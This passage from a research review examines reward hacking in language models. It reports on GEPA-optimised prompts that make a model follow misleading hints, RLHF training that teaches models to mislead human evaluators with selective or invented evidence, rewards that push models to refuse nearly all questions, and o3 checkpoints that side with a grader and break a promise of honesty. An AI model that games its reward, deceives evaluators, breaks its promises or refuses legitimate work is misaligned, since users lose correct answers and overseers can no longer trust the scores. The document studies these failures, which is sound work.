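| Stronger model, using the reaction | Stronger model, question only | 19% | 48% |
| Original model's next answer | Original answer | 25% | 58% |

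Both answers in a comparison had the same input, so a shift common to both could not change the winner. In the third row, adding the reaction must have changed the winner in at least 29% of the pairs.

Neither column measures correctness. Scoring an answer without the user's reaction ignores what the user turned out to want, while including the reaction may reward compliance with a mistaken complaint. GPT-4o mini identified the reactions, and in a test on fully labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback. Some of the messages treated as reactions may therefore have been new requests, and an answer to a new request should lose when the reward model judges it as a response to the old question.

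### How GEPA optimises a system prompt

The other route, through the answers, is easier to study when a program can check them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a method that rewrites a system prompt to raise a reward.

In the experiments, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered questions under the current system prompt. An optimiser model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5) then received that prompt and ten examples of questions, answers and rewards, and wrote new instructions. GEPA tested the candidates and based further revisions on the more successful ones. Each run had a budget of 1,000 reward evaluations.

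One of the tasks, Hinted MMLU, uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Half of the questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. For example, one question asks who Zeus's father is. The right answer is C, Cronus, but the prompt contains fake grading code that accepts only D, Apollo.

The proxy reward is 1 for choosing the hinted answer on a question with a hint, or the right answer on a question without one. The true reward is 1 only for the right answer, so its average is plain accuracy. The hacking rate is the share of hinted questions on which the model chooses the hinted answer. If exactly half of the questions have hints, then

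proxy reward = ½ × (accuracy without hints + hacking rate)

true reward = ½ × (accuracy without hints + accuracy with hints)

### Proxy reward and accuracy in Hinted MMLU

Before optimisation, Qwen3-30B-A3B followed some of the hints. GEPA made it follow hints much more often, which raised the proxy reward and lowered accuracy. The table gives the results of the highest-reward system prompt for each of the six kinds of hint.

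| Form of the hint | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own earlier answer | 0.86 | 0.40 | 94% |
| Fake grading code | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| A belief stated in the question | 0.87 | 0.38 | 96% |
| A message claiming unauthorised access to the answer | 0.90 | 0.38 | 94% |
| A black square beside one option | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |

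With the black square, the model chose the hinted answer every time, so the hinted questions added 0.50 to the proxy reward and nothing to accuracy. The other half added 0.39 to both, so the model got 78% of those questions right.

An equally able model that ignored every hint would have an accuracy of 0.78 and a proxy reward of about 0.43, including the few wrong answers that happened to match the hint. If it followed every hint instead, its proxy reward would double and its accuracy would halve.

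These figures come from questions that GEPA had not used to write the prompts. Testing on new questions is not enough to detect this kind of failure, because the prompt's rule raises the proxy reward on those questions too. Detecting the loss of accuracy requires checking the answers against the answer key.

All six prompts came from runs in which the researchers had told the optimiser to include any strategy that raised the reward, even if it exploited a flaw. In Hinted MMLU, this instruction raised the final proxy reward by an average of 0.06, though GEPA usually discovered the hints quickly without it. In each of the other two tasks, only one run without the instruction reached a hacking rate above 60%.

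A model can also fail to follow a high-scoring strategy stated in its system prompt. When the hint was the assistant's own earlier answer, the user's message included an instruction not to anchor on it, which Qwen3-30B-A3B often followed instead of the system prompt. With one optimised prompt, deleting that instruction raised the average reward from 0.69 to 0.87.

### Removing the instructions that exploit the reward

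An optimised system prompt is readable, so a developer can delete the instructions that exploit the reward and keep the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitisation. They had Gemini 3 Pro edit the prompts using a description of the exploit.

One prompt for the fake grading code had two instructions. The first was to select the answer in the code "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy", and the second was to write the answer in a fixed format. Sanitisation removed the first and kept the second. Across all of Hinted MMLU, sanitisation lowered the hacking rate and raised accuracy.

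Keeping the format instruction is reasonable because the checker gives no reward to an answer it cannot parse. Such an instruction can raise measured accuracy without helping the model solve any question it could not already solve.

The sanitised prompts sometimes still encouraged the exploit indirectly. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the answer from the fake code more often. A developer therefore has to test an edited prompt as well as read it.

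In another task, Word Chain, the model must connect two words through common phrases and then list possible objections to its own chain. GPT-5 mini reads the whole answer, including the objections, before judging the chain, so admitting a weakness can lower the proxy reward. The best prompt told the model never to express doubt.

The true reward in Word Chain is the average of two numbers. One is GPT-5 mini's score for the chain without any commentary, and the other is the share of answers that contain genuine self-criticism. The hacking rate is the share without it. We can therefore work out the score for the chains:

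chain score = 2 × true reward − (1 − hacking rate)

The best prompt had a proxy reward of 0.63, a true reward of 0.24 and a hacking rate of 92%. The implied chain score is 0.48 − 0.08, or 0.40, so the same judge gave the same chains 0.63 with the confident commentary and about 0.40 without it.

The same calculation helps interpret the effect of sanitisation. The specific method gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the Word Chain exploit, while the generic method asked it to remove anything that exploited a flaw in the scoring. The results are averaged over many runs.

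| | True reward | Hacking rate | Implied chain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 0.392 | 47.0% | 0.254 |
| After specific sanitisation | 0.492 | 24.7% | 0.231 |
| After generic sanitisation | 0.412 | 43.4% | 0.258 |

Specific sanitisation raised the true reward by 0.10, entirely through more frequent self-criticism, which counts for half of that reward. The chains themselves did not improve. Generic sanitisation had little effect because Gemini 3 Pro did not identify an instruction to omit criticism as an exploit. The sanitiser received the system prompt but not the users' messages, which contained explicit requests for criticism. In Hinted MMLU, the two methods worked about equally well.

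None of these rewards comes from a learned reward model. Hinted MMLU uses a fixed rule, and the other tasks use LLM judges. Biddulph describes each reward function as "intentionally exploitable" in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a 2026 post on an earlier version of the work. The experiments show how far a system prompt can separate a score from accuracy when an exploit exists, but they do not measure how often ordinary reward models have exploits that are as easy to find.

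### A judge's preferred vocabulary

Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic change to a prompt raised the pass rate for "rationale alignment", an LLM judge's assessment of the explanations, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, an exploit that nobody had built in on purpose. The share of reported defects that were real (precision) did not change.

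The rise of 57 percentage points therefore did not reflect more reliable defect reports. The system could still have found more defects, since precision does not count the ones it misses. But the explanation given for the rise is matching wording, which would raise the pass rate even if the system found the same defects as before.

Hinted MMLU rewards wrong answers directly, so accuracy falls as the proxy reward rises. A preference for certain words can raise a score while accuracy stays the same. The second problem is harder to notice, because users see no new errors and the developer sees a large improvement in the score.

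Wahi also reports a failure in which corrupted labels led the optimisation process to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. An exact comparison with an answer key would not have helped, since the key contained the errors.

One safeguard is to include a few test items with deliberately wrong reference answers. A system that reasons normally should fail them, so a pass suggests that it has access to the labels or has found another exploit. Hinted MMLU is similar, since choosing the hinted answer reveals that the model is following the hint. The items with wrong reference answers must be left out of the accuracy figure, or a developer who optimises that figure will favour wrong answers.

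### Comparing weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares training the weights, selecting among samples and revising a prompt as ways of using a score to change a system's outputs. All three can exploit the same error. If a scorer overrates long answers, training can make answers longer, best-of-N sampling can pick the longest one, and an optimised prompt can include an instruction to elaborate.

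Best-of-N sampling, training and system prompts differ in what a developer can limit. Best-of-N returns only answers that the model has sampled, and the choice of N caps its KL divergence from the original distribution. Training can shift probability much more flexibly, but a KL penalty can restrain it. Limiting a prompt's length does not reliably limit the change in behaviour, since one sentence can change every answer while a long addition may have little effect. In Hinted MMLU, the shortened prompt for the fake grading code had only 208 characters and still produced a proxy reward of 0.87.

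If a developer can measure the KL divergence, it limits how much the scorer's average overestimate can change:

change in average overestimate ≤ M × √(KL/2)

Here M is the difference between the scorer's largest and smallest possible errors. If scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2. A KL divergence of 0.02 then limits the change to 0.20. For best-of-4, with a divergence of about 0.64, the limit is 1.13, which is too loose to be very useful.

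A larger divergence does not always mean more reward hacking. Wahi illustrates this with five possible answers and two faulty scorers:

| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

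The average true quality is 0.31 at the start. Best-of-N raises it to 0.68 at N = 8, but scorer A overrates rare answers, so true quality then falls towards 0.10 as N grows and best-of-N increasingly selects answer e. A simple mathematical stand-in for prompt optimisation ends at 0.60 because it can shift the probabilities only in a limited way and so cannot concentrate them on answer e.

Scorer B overrates an answer that is already common. The same limited method makes that answer even more common, and true quality falls to 0.04. Limiting how far a prompt can change behaviour therefore gives little protection when the scorer overrates a common answer. Real prompts may behave differently from this stand-in, so the example does not show whether prompts are generally safer or more dangerous than best-of-N.

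Prompt changes and selection can also reinforce each other. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain an error that the scorer overrates. A sample of 32 answers has a 28% chance of including at least one of these. If a new system prompt raises the share to 10%, the chance rises to 97%. The KL limit for best-of-N does not cover the combined change, because it only bounds the distance from the model with the new prompt.

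### Tasks where the system prompt matters

How much a system prompt can change accuracy depends on the task. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, with the AIME maths competition. A program checked every answer on both, so the average reward equalled accuracy. The lead researcher, Zhaolin Gao, is not the Gao who ran the over-optimisation experiments.

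They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write 16 system prompts, then sampled 128 answers to each question under every prompt. Measured accuracy varies between system prompts partly because some prompts are better and partly by chance. For one question, N system prompts and M answers per prompt,

expected variance = (N − 1)/N × average of p(1 − p)/M + variance of p

where p is the true success rate under each system prompt. The first term comes from chance, and the second from real differences between the prompts.

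For example, if eight of 16 system prompts succeed 40% of the time and the other eight 60%, the real differences contribute 0.01 to the variance in measured success rates. Chance contributes 0.225 with one answer per system prompt, which makes the better prompts hard to identify, but only 0.0018 with 128 answers each.

Real differences between system prompts were larger than chance variation on IFBench but smaller on AIME. Optimising the system prompt so raised accuracy on IFBench, in training and on new instructions, but had almost no effect on AIME. GEPA showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that a general reminder to check every constraint helps with many instructions, whereas two maths problems may need different approaches.

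System prompts mattered for some of the AIME problems. Optimising a prompt for one problem at a time produced larger gains on problems whose success rate depended more on the prompt. Averaging over many problems hid the differences between prompts. For example, if a model solves two problems 60% and 40% of the time with one system prompt, and 40% and 60% of the time with another, its average is 50% with both.

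The p1 method therefore trains on a few problems where the choice of system prompt matters most. With only two AIME 2024 problems, Gao and colleagues found a system prompt that improved results on other reasoning benchmarks and also helped a larger Qwen model. The lack of improvement on the full set of problems was partly a failure of the search, and does not mean that no system prompt can help with maths.

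These differences between tasks also help interpret a learned reward model's score. A new system prompt can plausibly raise both score and accuracy substantially on instruction following. But most of the tested prompts left accuracy on competition maths nearly unchanged, so a large rise in score there is more likely to come from presentation, and a developer should check the final answers before treating it as an improvement.

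## Training on the score and the drift away from correctness

When developers train a language model on reward-model scores, each update starts from the answers that earlier updates made more common, so small errors in the score can build up. As they do, the model shifts from doing the task towards doing whatever raises the score, which is called proxy-objective drift.

Training on the score can cause this drift in two ways. It makes high-scoring answers more common, which alone can shift the model's answers toward those the reward model scores less reliably. The model may also learn to pursue the score itself, by working out what the reward model scores highly and producing that.

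### How training makes a fixed reward model less reliable

If β is the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF, the ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/β)

A smaller β allows more optimisation. Take the earlier example in which 60% of answers are right and score 3, 39% are wrong and score 1, and 1% are wrong and score 5:

| | Mean score | Right answers | Pairs in the right order |
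|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.24 | 60% | 97.5% |
| β = 1 | 3.06 | 83% | 42% |
| β = 0.5 | 3.93 | 52% | 1.3% |

The last column shows how often a right answer from the model outscores a wrong one. This rate falls even though the reward model stays the same, because training removes most of the ordinary wrong answers and leaves the ones that score too high.

With β = 1, accuracy has risen by 23 points, but the reward model already ranks most pairs in the wrong order, so its reliability falls before accuracy does. A developer who tested it only on answers from before training would still measure its reliability at 97.5%.

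### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a three-part explanation of reward hacking called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis.

Objective compression means that an evaluator reduces many qualities of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to a simple score. Quite different answers can then get the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator might score a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally.

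Training on the score pushes the model towards answers whose scores are too high, because these are often easier to produce than good answers. This effect, called optimisation amplification, would explain why scores from the gold reward model rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

In evaluator–policy co-adaptation, the evaluator and the language model (the "policy") change in response to each other. Wang and colleagues argue that this often preserves the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

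They describe reward hacking as inevitable when developers optimise against compressed rewards. Wahi objects that compression alone does not make it inevitable, because a single number can preserve the ranking of answers that a task requires. If only the final answer to a maths problem matters, a checker that outputs 1 or 0 loses no relevant information.

Wahi also distinguishes co-adaptation from adaptation to a fixed evaluator. Most of the experiments described so far kept the reward model fixed, so they are evidence only about compression and amplification. The hypothesis is useful for classifying failures, but it gives no formula for when score and accuracy will diverge.

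### Answers that convince people without being correct

If a reward model imitates human judgement, training on it could also produce answers that mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing human approval with correctness before and after training. Jiaxin Wen, the lead researcher, is not the Wen who studied how reward-model accuracy relates to over-optimisation.

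One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A language model based on Llama 2 7B chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models: a task-specific one that learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and a general one that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

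The other task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, but the training reward required only the two simplest. The researchers chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests.

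The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the QuALITY answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The QuALITY evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
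|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two options.

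These figures also show which kind of mistake became more common. If correctness did not change at all, then

change in approval = change in wrong approvals − change in wrong rejections

change in error rate = change in wrong approvals + change in wrong rejections

with everything measured as a share of all answers. On APPS, wrong approvals rose by about 14 points and wrong rejections stayed the same. With the task-specific reward model, wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points and wrong rejections by 4.8, so evaluators also became worse at recognising right answers.

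The evaluators' comments suggest how the answers misled them. On QuALITY, the trained models defended wrong choices with selective or invented evidence. On APPS, they wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

### Missing information in the QuALITY experiment

Other researchers later examined the code and found that the QuALITY setup gave the language model little chance to learn correct answers. Neither reward model received the passage, so both could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. During training, the language model received only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question.

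When the critics reran the original training, the model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. They also found that the APPS setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

They then repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward model and gave the full passage to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. The reward rose, and accuracy rose with it to over 70%.

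When the critics shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, and the new language model or the new prompts must explain why accuracy no longer fell. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment.

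The original team replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate, because people with little time cannot check long passages either. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they had neither told the models to deceive people nor directly rewarded deception.

The human evaluators did have the passages, so the original result still shows that training on a reward with little information about correctness can produce answers that mislead people. But it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because there the reward model normally receives the same material as the language model.

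### Maths training with a learned reward

A learned reward can also improve accuracy about as much as an exact checker does. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduced ICRM, an in-context reward model whose prompt includes pairs of answers that show what it should prefer. For maths, the prompt included eight pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution.

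ICRM gives each answer a utility u, which serves as its Bradley–Terry score, and a confidence s. For reinforcement learning, the two are combined:

score = ln(1 + e^s) × u

An answer with a utility of 2 therefore scores 2.6 if s = 1 but only 0.6 if s = −1.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the predicted preference approaches 100%, which encourages ever larger score gaps. ICRM's loss has a penalty that prevents this. With N example pairs and a penalty setting λ, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference is

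(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

For N = 8 and λ = 0.1, this is 81/82, or 98.8%. Hong and colleagues present this as protection against over-optimisation. It limits the score gaps that the loss favours on training pairs, but does not guarantee accurate scores for the new answers a language model may find during reinforcement learning.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on maths problems with four different rewards. The correlations in the table come from answers the language model wrote before this training.

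| Reward | Correlation with correctness | MATH-500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.2% |
| Exact checker | – | 50.4% |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.663 | 51.4% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 0.685 | 50.2% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 0.691 | 53.8% |

All four rewards raised accuracy by at least 13 points, so training on a learned score does not necessarily move a model away from correctness. The results do not establish that ICRM is better than the checker. Its lead of 3.4 points is 17 of 500 problems, and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, assuming the two results are independent. ICRM with λ = 0.5 had almost the same correlation but did slightly worse than the checker.

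Training on a learned reward can sometimes improve a model faster than training on the true one. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when the answers a model is likely to write get very similar rewards. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

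An exact checker can give every attempt at a hard problem the same reward, which provides no information about which attempt was better. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.95^8, or 66%. When they all fail, a learned reward can still give a nearly correct attempt a higher score than a hopeless one.

In experiments that treated a gold reward model as the truth, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy could initially raise the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. With longer training on the same proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner than it did under gold-score training, and sometimes fell. Hong and colleagues did not test whether reward variance explains their result, and their correlations cannot show how reliable ICRM's scores were by the end of training.

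### Rewards for factual accuracy

Developers have also designed rewards specifically to make language models more factual. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) compared five such methods by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each. None substantially improved on the original model on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts for longer answers.

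One method, FactGRPO, divides an answer into T factual claims and searches for evidence for each. If the evidence supports S of them, the main part of the reward is

S / (1 + T)

If a biography makes 10 relevant claims and evidence supports four of them, this part of the reward is 4/11, or 0.36. Adding 10 true claims about something else raises it to 14/21, or 0.67. The full reward also includes an LLM judge's assessment of relevance, but that assessment had little influence.

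In one case, the prompt was for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him and then described garden designers in general. The answer scored 0.93 for factual support and 0 for relevance.

The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, but training did not clearly make such claims more common. They appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with FactGRPO, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for models that wrote long answers. Amatya and colleagues ran only about a tenth of the published training, and the reward barely rose during that training. They found an error in the reward that a model could exploit, but longer training would be needed to show whether it causes drift.

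They also scored each trained model's answers with the other methods' rewards. The table shows the change in average reward relative to the original model's answers. The rewards use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Answers from | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | −0.09 | −0.25 | +0.05 | 0 | +2.16 |
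| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40 | −2.24 | −0.35 | +1.03 | −3.97 |

FactGRPO's answers ranked first under its own reward and last under the other four. They ranked first only because all the other answers failed that reward's format check. The FLAME reward scored FLAME's own answers lower than the original model's. Part of the disagreement between rewards may come from the prompts, since the researchers used short questions for the KnowRL reward and prompts that called for longer answers for the FactGRPO reward.

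KnowRL shows how a reward can favour refusing to answer. The correctness part of its reward is 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If a model is right with probability p, the average reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so refusing is rewarded more whenever p is below two thirds.

In four training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 96% of questions. These runs either skipped a preliminary training stage or used a higher learning rate than the published one. In a fifth run, which followed the published procedure, the model refused about 0.2% of questions, so the reward does not always lead to high refusal rates.

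The released KnowRL model refused to answer 93% of 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 10% for the model it was trained from. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but the reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because that measure excludes refusals.

### Learning to pursue the grader's approval

In all of these experiments, training could have made high-scoring answers more common without the model representing the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

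Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred list comprehensions and users who preferred for-loops, which are two ways of building a list in Python. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions.

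The documents had to describe the grader and the users as having conflicting preferences, because when only one party's preference was described, models tended to infer that others shared it. The researchers left the preferences out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

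They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed little.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

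| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high.

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it was trained on any documents. The large gap therefore comes mainly from the other copy, which mostly kept its promise after being trained on documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than before, perhaps because documents about honesty made honesty more prominent.

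These results are evidence about a model's motives, in the limited sense of what its choices depend on, but not about its accuracy. Højmark and colleagues chose features for which neither option is better. For example, a program that uses a comprehension is no more correct than an equivalent one that uses a loop. If the grader is an exact checker, a model that pursues the checker's approval may give very accurate answers, because correct answers earn the reward.

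The same model can give wrong answers when its prompt indicates that the grader rewards them. In a transcript the researchers selected as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint answered with an even number.

A fall in accuracy is not evidence of reward-seeking either. In the example with β, the share of correct answers falls from 83% to 52% as optimisation increases, even though the calculation does not assume that the model has any beliefs about a grader.
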